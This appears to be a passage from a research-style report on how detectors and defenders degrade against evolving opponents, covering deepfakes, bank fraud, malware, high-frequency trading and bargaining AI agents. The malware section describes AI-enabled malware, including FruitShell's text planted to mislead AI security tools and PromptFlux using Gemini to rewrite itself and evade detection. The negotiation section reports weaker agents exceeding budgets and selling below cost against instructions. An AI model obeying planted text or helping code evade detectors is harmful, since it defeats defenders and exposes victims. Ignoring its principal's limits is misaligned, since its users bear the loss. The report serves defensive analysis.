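| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that scores fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though the scores they list for individual video detectors work out to a fall of about 41%. These percentages understate the loss, because a detector that scores 0.5 is no better than guessing. In every medium, the free detectors lost about nine tenths or more of their advantage over guessing. One audio detector with a perfect score on its original benchmark did worse than guessing on the new material.

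So a fixed measure can mislead about a defender as easily as about an attacker. But age isn't the only reason for the fall. People submitted items to TrueMedia.org when they couldn't tell whether they were real, so the new collection is probably harder than a random sample of fakes from the same year. Still, unfamiliarity seems to explain much of the fall, because most of the free detectors did much better on 40% of the new material after training on the other 60%. Two of the video detectors had been on average 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from newer, diffusion-based generators than on other videos. Retraining reduced that gap to about 5%.

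The recovery may not last if fraudsters adapt, and some disguises take little effort. Adding background music made the retrained audio detectors 18% less accurate and much more likely to miss a fake. None of the commercial detectors reached 90% accuracy. The best audio detector scored 89%, but this is probably too high because, when the team couldn't tell from a clip's sources whether it was real, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake.

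None of these figures measures how often a fake gets past a bank. The collection is largely social media material, including political speeches. A bank can also check the customer's device and ask for a particular movement on camera. To learn its own risk, a bank would have to test its whole identity check against current fakes.

Firms and supervisors worried about AI impersonation in 2026 but had little data on losses. PwC Legal's advice to financial firms for that year calls AI a "force multiplier" for impersonation and recommends stronger identity checks in call centres, along with prompts that make customers pause before paying. The payment processor Adyen reported that payment crime was declining overall but moving towards AI and towards hard-to-spot abuse by genuine customers (Adams, 2026, *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*).

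The EBA and ECB record whether the fraudster or a deceived customer made the payment, but not whether the fraud involved AI. Their data therefore can't show how much AI contributed to the rise in manipulation. AI can't be the whole explanation, since manipulation already accounted for more than half of credit-transfer fraud in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

### What a fraud rate can miss

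Outcome rates are available only after a delay. The EBA and ECB published their figures for 2024 in December 2025, almost two years after the earliest of those payments. Austria's provisional figures for the first half of 2026 came sooner, in November. A provider sees its own 90-day rate much sooner, but it can exceed the limit for two quarters before it has to stop using the exemption. This delay is tolerable for card fraud because the average fraudulent payment is €76 and banks can often refund it. The delay would be much harder to accept for irreversible harm, because an outcome rate rises only after the harm has begun.

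The rates also depend on what providers notice and how they classify it. Thirteen countries reported no direct-debit fraud for 2024, probably because customers can reclaim a direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason, and providers don't have to find out whether fraud was behind the refund. Providers also classed 26% of the remote card payments they hadn't authenticated as outside the authentication rules. The EBA and ECB think this share is too high and want to know whether providers are applying the rules correctly.

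Even when the data are accurate, whether fraud appears to be rising or falling can depend on the measure. Between the first half of 2022 and the second half of 2024, the value of instant credit transfers in the EU countries with full data rose by 74% and the value of fraud in them by 59%, so fraud per euro fell by about 9%. But the number of transfers rose by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%, so the number of frauds per transfer rose by about 39%. The EU's limits use value alone. The choice of period also matters. Austria's losses in the first half of 2026 were 12% higher than a year earlier but 27% lower than in the previous six months.

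Rounding can also hide a trend. The EBA and ECB describe the overall fraud rate as stable at about 0.002% of the value of all payments, but a rate that rose by 50%, from 0.0016% to 0.0024%, would still round to 0.002%.

An average fraud rate can hide rare large losses. A provider that handles €10 billion of remote credit transfers in a quarter could lose €400,000 to a single caller posing as a company's chief executive. If that were its only fraud, its rate would be 0.004%, which is within even the tightest limit. The rate would be the same if 4,000 customers had each lost €100. For a provider a tenth of the size, the same call would push the rate to 0.04%, above every limit for credit transfers, even if its defences were just as good. Total losses can also rise while the number of cases falls. In 2024, the number of fraudulent direct debits fell by about 38%, while their value tripled from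 €36 million to €112 million.

A provider's fraud rate can also improve because fraudsters have moved to other providers. Suppose two banks each handle €1 billion of remote card payments in a quarter and lose €500,000 to fraud, a rate of 0.05%. If one improves its monitoring and half of its fraud moves to the other, its rate falls to 0.025% and the other's rises to 0.075%. Total losses are still €1 million. A regulator can detect this by adding up losses across banks and types of payment, including those outside the exemption, but no single provider has all of that data.

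The EU can hold a bank to a fraud rate because the bank runs the defences and records the losses. An AI developer doesn't have the banks' data, and in most cases it can't tell whether its own model wrote the script or cloned the voice used in a fraud. It could use fraud rates to decide which abuses to look for, but not to estimate the risk from a particular model.

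## Malware and the programs that detect it

An AI developer can run a malware detector on its own computers and check whether a program gets past it, but it can't see a bank's fraud losses. This should make an opponent-relative measure easier to use for malware than for fraud, though a detector's score depends heavily on the age and mix of the test files. Researchers have reported near-perfect results for detectors that would have missed much of the following year's malware.

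The simplest detectors look for signatures, which are patterns taken from malware that someone has already analysed, so they are of little use against malware nobody has seen before. Detectors based on machine learning are meant to catch this unfamiliar malware too. Like statistical spam filters, they learn from labelled examples and flag anything that scores above a cut-off, but they use features such as a program's size, the text it contains and the system functions it calls.

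Two numbers describe how well this works. Recall is the share of malware that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged programs that really are malware. Researchers often combine them:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. Researchers commonly measure F1 by shuffling all their samples, training the detector on most of them and testing it on the rest. But most malware belongs to a family of closely related programs. After shuffling, nearly every family has members in both groups, so the detector has already trained on a relative of almost all the malware in the test. It may even have trained on programs written two years after the ones it has to identify. This makes the test easier than actual use, where a detector can train only on existing programs and may encounter malware from families it hasn't trained on.

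### Testing in order of time

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters for Android apps. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, in line with estimates for Android as a whole. They counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products had flagged it and as harmless if none had. They left out the doubtful apps in between, so detection is probably somewhat harder in real conditions.

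Two well-known malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, scored lower when they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016 than when they were tested on shuffled data. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's from 0.83 to 0.32.

Pendlebury and colleagues call this temporal bias. It can also arise when the malicious and harmless apps come from different years. The detector may then learn to tell new apps from old ones, for instance by using Android functions that didn't exist when the malware was written. With mismatched years, MaMaDroid scored 0.65, twice its score in a realistic test.

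Pendlebury and colleagues also describe a spatial bias, an unrealistic share of malware in the data. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a collection that was 86% malware. When they used 90% malware for both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even with the tests in chronological order, but a program that flagged every app would have scored 0.95.

They propose three rules to prevent these errors. All training data must be older than all test data, the malicious and harmless programs must come from the same period, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware.

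### Two detectors that start out equal

Even a time-ordered test gives a different answer depending on how long it runs. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore test a detector repeatedly, for example every month, and summarise the results as the area under time, or AUT:

**AUT = 1/(N − 1) × sum of (f(k) + f(k+1)) / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1**

Here f(k) is the detector's score in test period k, and N is the number of periods. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. The score can be F1, precision or recall.

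Suppose two detectors finish training on the same day. Each quarter, a tester measures their recall on that quarter's new malware, without retraining them:

| Quarter | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| **AUT** | **0.80** | **0.59** |

A test in the first quarter can't tell them apart. By the fifth, B misses twice as much malware as A.

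Suppose an AI model writes malware typical of the fifth quarter, which gets past A 30% of the time and B 60% of the time. If retraining restores the original 0.90, the malware gets past a fresh copy of either detector only 10% of the time. A tester who uses an old copy of B will make the model look six times as dangerous as it is against an up-to-date defender.

The real detectors behaved in much the same way. Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58 and a deep learning detector had 0.64, although the two had looked about equally good when tested on shuffled data. Drebin was better for the first few months, which the 24-month average hides, so the right choice for a company depended on how often it planned to update its detector.

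Updating the detector took little work. Each month, Pendlebury and colleagues picked the 1% of new apps that Drebin classified with the least confidence, added their correct labels and retrained it. This took 709 labels over two years and raised the AUT from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 apps raised it only to 0.82. By one estimate they cite, an average company can label 80 programs a day, so about nine days of labelling would have achieved more than half of the improvement gained by labelling every app. However, the extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

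A defender can also catch more malware by tolerating more false alarms. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained Drebin on data that was half malware, its average recall rose from 48% to 74%, but the number of harmless apps it flagged rose from 965 to 3,728. That one decision by the defender would have halved an attacker's chance of getting malware past Drebin, from 52% to 26%.

### Files that every product missed

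These results come from Android apps that are now about ten years old. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer collection of 3.2 million files, including Windows, Android and Linux programs and PDFs. All first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024 on VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues trained a standard detector on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12. It caught 94% of the malware while flagging 1% of the harmless files.

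They concluded that their detector resists several weeks of change. This suggests that a detector can stay useful between updates, though twelve weeks is too short to contradict the decay that Pendlebury and colleagues saw over two years.

The collection includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first. At least 30 days later, enough products detected each file for Joyce and colleagues to label it malicious. Their own detector did much worse on these files than on the ordinary test, scoring 0.57 compared with 0.997 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all possible cut-offs, where 1 is perfect.

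Some of that fall comes from the mix of files in the tests, not from evasion. Half of the files in the ordinary test were malicious, compared with 2% in the challenge test, and precision drops when malware is rare. The AUC, the measure used for the deepfake detectors, doesn't depend on the mix. It fell from 0.997 to 0.954, so the detector ranked a harmless file above a malicious one about fifteen times as often. Joyce and colleagues think the AUC overstates the detector's performance when malware is so rare, but its fall confirms that the challenge files were harder to classify.

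The challenge files were also harder to detect than malware that was merely new. Joyce and colleagues ran a separate test on 2,709 files from families that were missing from the training data. The detector scored 0.90 on these, even though malware made up less than 1% of the files in that test. The challenge files came from all 64 weeks, so most of them were no newer than the training data. Testing a detector on files newer than its training data accounts for changes in malware over time, but a tester has to collect malware that is good at hiding specifically to measure how well the detector catches it.

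A later paper, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), evaluates detectors on malware designed to fool them and also notes the substantial drop on the challenge set.

Even the challenge set contains only malware that was eventually detected. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it in a second scan at least 30 days later, so malware that was still undetected by then would have counted as harmless.

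### Malware that uses language models

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described five malware families with new AI features and said which of them attackers had actually used:

| Malware | Role of the language model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PromptSteal | Writes the commands that collect documents and system information | Used in operations |
| QuietVault | Searches the infected computer for more secrets to steal | Used in operations |
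| FruitShell | None, but the malware contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Used in operations |
| PromptFlux | Rewrites the malware's own code to avoid detection | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Writes the ransomware's scripts while it runs | Experimental |

Google found a Russian military hacking group using PromptSteal against Ukraine, the first time the company had seen malware query a language model during a real operation. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, NYU researchers built PromptLock as a proof of concept, and the security company ESET mistook it for an active threat.

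PromptFlux was the only one of the five that used a language model to hide from detectors. One version prompted Google's Gemini to rewrite the malware's code every hour. But in the samples Google examined, the developer had switched off the self-rewriting function, and the malware couldn't yet compromise a victim's device. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected to it.

In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried to count how much of this malware reaches anyone. It gathered 405 samples with some connection to AI and searched for them on the computers of the company's customers. It found 12, and Palo Alto's product raised an alert on all of them. The others were mostly proofs of concept, files that companies had used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with a name like "ChatGPT"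 attached.

That is decent evidence that much of the AI malware in public collections isn't in use, but weaker evidence that AI malware gets caught. Seven of the 12 samples were versions of one ransomware strain, FunkSec, and in some of the others AI played a part only in the branding or delivery. The data from customers' computers also end in June 2025, more than a year before Unit 42 published the report.

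The search method also matters, because Unit 42 looked for exact copies of known files, and a program that a language model writes for a single victim will have no copies elsewhere. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes such a case. The security company Huntress investigated a break-in on 3 June 2026 and recovered an apparently AI-written script that the intruder had used to map the victim's network. The rest of the intrusion was conventional and began with a stolen password. Signatures can't detect a one-off script, so defenders have to look for suspicious behaviour instead.

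Attackers now routinely use AI to write code. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Cisco's Talos team had collected from attackers' computers, which ran ordinary commercial tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported in February that attackers had become more productive at developing malware in late 2025. The group's May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards "industrial-scale application" of generative models, and its November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent systems.

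Malware that queries language models has also become more elaborate. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries four models before choosing its next action and can keep running if one is unavailable. Its discovery alone doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack.

### Which detector, and on what date?

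If a developer sets a capability threshold at "can write malware that evades detection", whether an AI system meets it can depend on when the malware is scanned. The challenge files in EMBER2024 evaded about 70 antivirus products when they first appeared on VirusTotal. A month or more later, several of those products detected the same files.

A tester therefore has to name the detector and say when its makers last updated it. The tester should also report how many false alarms the detector allows and whether it only scans files or also watches what they do. A product's file scan can miss malware that its behavioural checks catch. The most widespread sample in Unit 42's study, a fake recipe app, at first got past Palo Alto's file scan because it carried what looked like a legitimate digital signature, but the product's behavioural checks then flagged it.

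A developer could run each new model against both a frozen copy of a detector, which allows a fair comparison between this year's model and last year's, and the current version of the same detector, with all its updates. If a new model does better than its predecessor against the frozen copy but no better against the current version, defenders have kept up so far. Testers could also record how long the malware stays undetected as the updates arrive, since a program that goes undetected for a day is a smaller problem than one that goes undetected for three months.

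AI can help malware writers in ways other than evading detection. FunkSec's developer, who probably had help from a language model, produced seven versions in six days, and the detection product caught them all. AI seems to have increased the number of attempts, which an evasion test doesn't measure.

PromptSteal would have fallen below the threshold for a different reason. It relied on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google is watching that choice closely. Google could cut off PromptFlux because it depended on Gemini, but no developer can recall a model that people have already downloaded. PromptSteal needed only one-line Windows commands from the model, and a threshold low enough to cover that ability would probably have applied to almost every coding model available.

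## High-speed trading

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. They mostly compete against firms like themselves, unlike malware writers and antivirus companies, which do different jobs. In 2018 and 2019 they accounted for about 60% of share trading by volume on EU trading venues, according to the *Final report on algorithmic trading* (2021) by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. Speed and profits are both easy to measure, so researchers have been able to check whether a trader's profits depend on its absolute speed or only on its speed relative to other traders.

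### A race for an old price

Some assets are almost interchangeable. A futures contract on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that holds the same shares should rise and fall together. When the futures price jumps, however, offers to trade the fund at the old price stay open for a moment. Latency arbitrage means trading on such an offer before its owner can withdraw it. (Latency is the delay between a signal and the response to it.)

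Suppose a market maker, a firm that earns money by continually quoting prices to buy and sell, is offering to sell 1,000 shares of the fund at $100.01. The futures price then jumps, raising the value of each share to $100.05.

1. Five equally fast firms see the jump at the same moment. One of them is the market maker.
2. The market maker sends a message to withdraw its offer.
3. The other four send orders to buy at $100.01.
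4. The exchange processes the five messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

If one of the buyers comes first, it gets the shares for 4 cents less than they are worth and can lock in the gain by selling futures. It makes $40, the market maker loses $40 and the other three buyers get nothing. If the withdrawal comes first, nobody makes anything.

The market maker is as fast as its rivals and has the same information, but its single message has to arrive before four others. It therefore loses the race four times out of five, for an average loss of $32 each time the price jumps like this. To cover such losses, it has to leave a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors pay for that whenever they trade.

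### Faster firms, same prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied this trade using exchange data from 2005 to 2011. The prices of the futures and the fund moved almost perfectly together over a minute or an hour, but the correlation disappeared over a millisecond, which created the opportunities for arbitrage. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but its profitability stayed the same, according to Romero's (2015) summary for the Richmond Fed, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*.

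One might expect competition to eat away at the profit, as it does when a second shop opens on a street. It doesn't here because the traders' speed has no effect on what there is to win:

**prize = (new value − old price) × number of shares on offer**

In the example, the first firm to trade collects the whole $40, whether it takes 50 milliseconds or 5. Faster firms shorten the time the old offer lasts, but they don't change the size of the prize, which depends on how far the futures price jumped.

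In the model Budish and colleagues built to explain this, firms can also pay to become faster. Suppose the prizes from such trades add up to $10 million a year and five equally fast firms win $2 million each. If each spends $1.5 million on a better connection, they remain equally fast and each still wins $2 million but keeps only $500,000. A firm that refuses to spend saves $1.5 million but loses nearly every race, so all five pay. Together they spend $7.5 million without changing the result. In the model, firms keep spending until they have used up the gains, and investors bear the cost.

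Trading firms have spent heavily on small gains in speed. Romero describes a $300 million cable, built in 2010, that cut the transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. Some traders reportedly paid up to $300,000 a month to use it. Within a few years, microwave towers and lasers had made it look obsolete.

Now suppose that a regulator in 2005 had decided that any trader able to respond within 10 milliseconds was fast enough to need special attention. Here is how a trader exactly at that limit would have done:

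| | 2005 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Median life of an opportunity | 97 milliseconds | 7 milliseconds |
| Trader's response time | 10 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| Result in the median case | 87 milliseconds early | 3 milliseconds late |

The same trader would have won easily in 2005 and usually lost in 2011. It would still have caught some opportunities in 2011, since half of all opportunities lasted more than 7 milliseconds. But the limit would no longer have separated the firms that could take other people's money from those that couldn't. To keep pace with the median opportunity, the regulator would have had to make the limit about fourteen times stricter in six years.

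### Seeing who lost

The arbitrage between the S&P 500 futures and the fund was worth about $75 million a year, but it is only one of many such trades. To measure latency arbitrage across a whole market, researchers need data on all the firms that raced for each trade, but standard data on orders and trades show only the winners. They omit a firm that tries to buy at an old price and arrives too late.

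*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's message records to identify firms that lost trading races. A race occurs when several firms go for the same offer at nearly the same moment and some of them fail. The records include every failed order and every attempt to withdraw an offer that someone had already accepted. They cover the 350 largest listed British companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, with times accurate to a millionth of a second.

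The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the next firm's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order.

These races made up about 22% of FTSE 100 trading volume, or 44% under the most generous definition, which lets messages up to 3 milliseconds apart count as a race. The average race was worth only about £2. About a fifth of races lost money for the winner, judging by the price one second later, so the profit isn't quite as certain as in the example of the fund.

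Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses, which shows that they were largely racing each other. A firm could be among the fastest in the world and still lose constantly. A list of winners alone would have suggested that the six were too fast for everyone else. They also took money from slower firms, making about 80% of the successful trades against old offers while having posted only 42% of those offers.

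Aquilina and colleagues also worked out what this costs. They divided the profits from races by the value of trading, which gives what they call a latency arbitrage tax:

**tax = race profits / value of trading**

Latency arbitrage cost investors 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of trading outside races. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so this is about £5 on a £100,000 trade. The typical cost of trading, measured as the gap between the price paid and the middle of the market, was just over 3 basis points. Removing latency arbitrage would therefore cut that cost by about 17%. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage is worth around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. That figure is much less certain than the London ones because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data on one exchange.

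The tax is an outcome rate, like the fraud rates that European banks report. It would stay the same if every firm became twice as fast, and it would fall if exchanges found a way to protect market makers. A regulator watching the firms' speeds would see a change in the first case and none in the second.

### Rank and revenue

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) tests directly whether a firm earns more because it is fast or because it is faster than the others, which neither study of the arms race does. It uses records of trades in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. The records identify the traders, including 16 high-frequency firms.

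Baron and colleagues measured how quickly each firm could react when someone accepted one of its offers. They then compared two explanations for the firm's revenue: its reaction time in microseconds, a fixed measure, and its rank, meaning whether it was the fastest firm that month or among the fastest five. Reaction time predicted revenue well on its own, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect once they added rank.

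| Firm's rank by speed | Estimated revenue per day |
|---|---|
| Outside the fastest five | 10,894 kronor |
| Among the fastest five, but not first | 26,345 kronor |
| Fastest | 50,984 kronor |

The fastest firm therefore earned almost five times as much as the slow ones. It got to more of the opportunities but didn't make clearly more per krona traded, so it was probably no better at predicting prices.

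Over the five years, the fastest reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10, and by 2014 the rest of the leading group had nearly caught up. A firm that still took 62 microseconds would have fallen from first place to well behind the leaders without becoming any slower. Revenue stayed concentrated among a few firms, even though new ones entered the market. The new firms tended to be slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

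Fast firms might earn more for reasons other than speed, such as better staff. So Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to firms that kept their servers in its building. The firms that moved up the ranking improved their trading results more than those that moved down. But only seven firms changed rank, and Baron and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The larger comparison of ranks and reaction times is more convincing, though it can't rule out other causes by itself.

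### Two messages a second

EU law uses a fixed threshold to identify high-frequency traders. To count as one, a firm must have equipment designed to reduce delays, such as servers next to the exchange's, and its computers must decide on orders without human intervention. It must also send a lot of messages. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) sets that last requirement at an average of at least:

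- 2 messages per second for any single financial instrument, such as one company's shares, or
- 4 messages per second for all instruments on one trading venue.

Messages include orders, quotes and cancellations. The test counts only messages about instruments that are easy to buy and sell, and it is aimed at firms trading with their own money. ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2019) explains that firms calculate the average over each instrument's trading hours.

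Stockholm's exchange is open for 30,300 seconds a day. A firm that sends 50,000 messages a day about one share averages 1.7 per second, which is below the first limit. If it also sends 80,000 messages about other shares, with no more than 50,000 about any one of them, it is still below the first limit, but its average across all shares is 4.3 per second, which is above the second limit.

The threshold mainly decides whom regulators supervise. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), many firms that trade only for themselves don't need a licence, but they lose this exemption if they use high-frequency techniques. Firms that use these techniques must also keep detailed, time-ordered records of every order they place. Both rules apply whether or not the firm makes money from its speed.

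The message rate is a poor guide to who wins races. A firm that entered every race in FTSE 100 shares and sent one message per race would send about 53,700 messages a day. Over London's eight and a half hours of trading, that is less than 1.8 per second, which is below both limits. Real firms usually send far more messages because they keep replacing their own offers, but a firm could exceed the limits this way and still lose most of its races.

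The EU considered a relative test. In 2014, ESMA gave the Commission three options, according to a report to members by FIA (2015), a futures industry trade body. Two used fixed message rates. The third compared how long a firm's orders lasted before the firm changed or cancelled them with how long other orders lasted on the same venue. A firm would count as high-frequency if its median order lifetime was below a cut-off set between the 20th and 40th percentiles for the venue.

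This relative test would have kept up with the technology automatically, but most firms that had responded to an earlier version preferred a fixed one. They pointed out that under a relative test every venue would have "high-frequency" traders, even one where people did all the trading by hand. ESMA thought it could avoid this by including only the most actively traded instruments. A firm's status would also depend on what its competitors did. If the cut-off were 0.5 seconds, a firm whose median order lasted 0.4 seconds would be covered. If its rivals sped up and the cut-off fell to 0.3 seconds, the firm would no longer be covered, even though it had changed nothing. Firms could also game the test by placing some extra orders and leaving them open.

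The Commission chose fixed rates. ESMA revisited that choice in its 2021 report, asking whether fixed rates still made sense when trading kept getting faster. About half of the respondents were broadly satisfied with the definition. Some wanted speed measures that regulators would update regularly, while others said a moving standard wouldn't give firms enough certainty. ESMA recommended no change, and the UK's version of the regulation has the same two figures.

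ESMA's decision seems right for a licensing rule. Firms have to know whether they need a licence, and ESMA's *High-Frequency Trading (HFT) technique* (2017) tells them to check at least once a month. They can do that by counting their own messages, but they couldn't easily predict a percentile that depends on everyone else. The fixed threshold would be a mistake only if regulators used it to measure harm to investors, which the latency arbitrage tax is far better suited to measure.

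### Changing the rules of the race

As a remedy, Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, for example every 100 milliseconds, instead of processing orders one at a time. The exchange would collect all the orders that arrive in each interval and match them at a single price, without anyone having to measure a trader's speed.

In the earlier example, the market maker would have until the end of the interval to withdraw its offer at $100.01. If the futures price jumped 60 milliseconds before the auction, it wouldn't matter who reacted first, because the withdrawal would arrive in time. Speed would matter only if the jump came so late that a faster firm could get its order in and the market maker couldn't withdraw:

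**share of jumps where speed matters = speed advantage / length of the interval**

With an advantage of 10 microseconds and an interval of 100 milliseconds, this is one jump in 10,000. Even then, if several fast firms got their orders in, they would have to outbid each other for the shares. The price would rise towards $100.05, and most of the $40 would go to the market maker. A firm would gain very little by paying for a faster cable.

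In a letter to the US derivatives regulator, Budish and colleagues add that batching would give firms less reason to sacrifice reliable code for speed. They also expect fewer sudden, brief crashes, because more orders would be available at each price.

Defenders of high-frequency trading say that it makes markets more efficient and trading partners easier to find. Trading costs did fall as markets became electronic, as Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge, although most of the fall came in the early years, before the race had reached microseconds. Batch auctions would still allow computers to trade, so they wouldn't necessarily undo those gains. However, the estimated 17% saving was calculated from the costs of races, not measured in a trial in which an exchange switched to auctions.

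Switching could also be difficult for one exchange acting alone. The United States has 16 stock exchanges and more than 50 other venues that trade the same shares. If only one held auctions, its prices could be up to a tenth of a second behind the rest, and traders who needed to buy on one venue and sell on another might complete only half of the deal. Exchanges also earn fees from firms that put their servers close by, and those fees would probably fall if speed mattered less. Regulators have ruled on a few proposals to slow trading slightly, but they haven't agreed on a general approach.

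Even so, the idea matters beyond finance. A regulator that can change the rules of a contest may reduce the harm more reliably than one that tries to identify dangerous competitors, because it doesn't have to track how capable they are.

### When rivals use the same model

The London and Swedish data come from 2010 to 2015, so they can't show how current AI models affect markets. The EU's definition of algorithmic trading would cover such a model if it chose the timing, price or size of orders with little human involvement. But a language model that took several seconds to decide would lose every race described here, and it would probably send too few messages to count as a high-frequency trader.

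It could still make money by understanding news better than other traders. Suppose a share trades at $100, and a model reads the company's accounts and correctly concludes that it is worth $105. If no one else has noticed, the model's owner can buy at close to $100 without hurrying. If ten rival firms use the same model, they all reach that conclusion within moments. Sellers who also use the model will withdraw their offers, and the first firm to reach the remaining offers will take most of the gain. The insight has become a public signal, like the jump in the futures price, and the firms are again competing on speed.

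Testing a trading model on past prices wouldn't show how competition affects its profit, because past prices don't react to its trades. The test would show the same profit whether one firm used the model or a thousand did. To find out how much of that profit would remain, a tester could have the model trade in a simulated market against copies of itself and other current models, and measure how its earnings change as more of them join.

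## AI agents bargaining with each other

A shopper who lets an AI agent haggle over a used car is also in a contest, often without realising it. If the dealer's agent bargains better, the shopper pays more, even if their own agent works as intended. Some companies already delegate bargaining to AI agents. Walmart, for instance, uses them to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026).

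In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the buyer and the seller both use an agent. They had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, bargain over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller saw the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

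To see what a weaker agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. These are some of the results:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Average price compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
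| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |

Zhu and colleagues describe the last row as the seller earning 14% less, but the 14% is the fall in price, and profit falls much further. For example, one of their products is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. The seller makes about $3,750 at a discount of 6.1%, but only about $700 at 17.4%.

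Weaker agents disobeyed their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 12% of its negotiations as a buyer and sold below cost in 8% as a seller, compared with 3% and 0.5% for o3. Some buyers revealed their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Others kept haggling after the seller had named its final price, until they hit the 30-round limit. Buyers with large budgets got smaller discounts, by up to nine percentage points. Part of that gap is probably automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it.

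### A grid of buyers and sellers

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, measured how two agents divide the gains from a deal. Suppose a seller would accept $900 for a used laptop and a buyer would pay up to $1,200. Neither knows the other's limit. Any price in between benefits both, and the $300 gap is the surplus they are bargaining over:

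**buyer's share = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)**

At $1,050 each side gets half. At $1,165 the buyer gets only 12%.

Five models bargained in all 25 pairings over the same 600 listings, of which 400 allowed a deal that suited both sides. The grid shows the buyer's average share of the surplus when they reached one:

| Buyer's model | DeepSeek-V3 sells | Gemini 2.5 Flash sells | GPT-4.1 sells | Gemini 2.5 Pro sells | o3 sells | Row average |
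|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 62% | 53% | 56% | 33% | 32% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 51% | 50% | 37% | 29% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 37% | 40% | 27% | 23% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 41% | 39% | 23% | 20% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 30% | 27% | 17% | 12% | 24% |

Sellers usually did better, partly because they named the first price. But the buyer's model also made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash's row average is 24%, or about $73 of the $300 at stake on the laptop. Someone who used it against o3 would keep only about $35.

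The row average treats all five sellers as equally common. If four in five merchants used o3 and the rest were spread evenly over the other models, the expected share for a Gemini 2.5 Flash user would fall from 24% to 15%. Counting completed deals would be even more misleading, because Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 92% of the possible deals with o3, its highest rate with any seller, even though that pairing left its user with the least.

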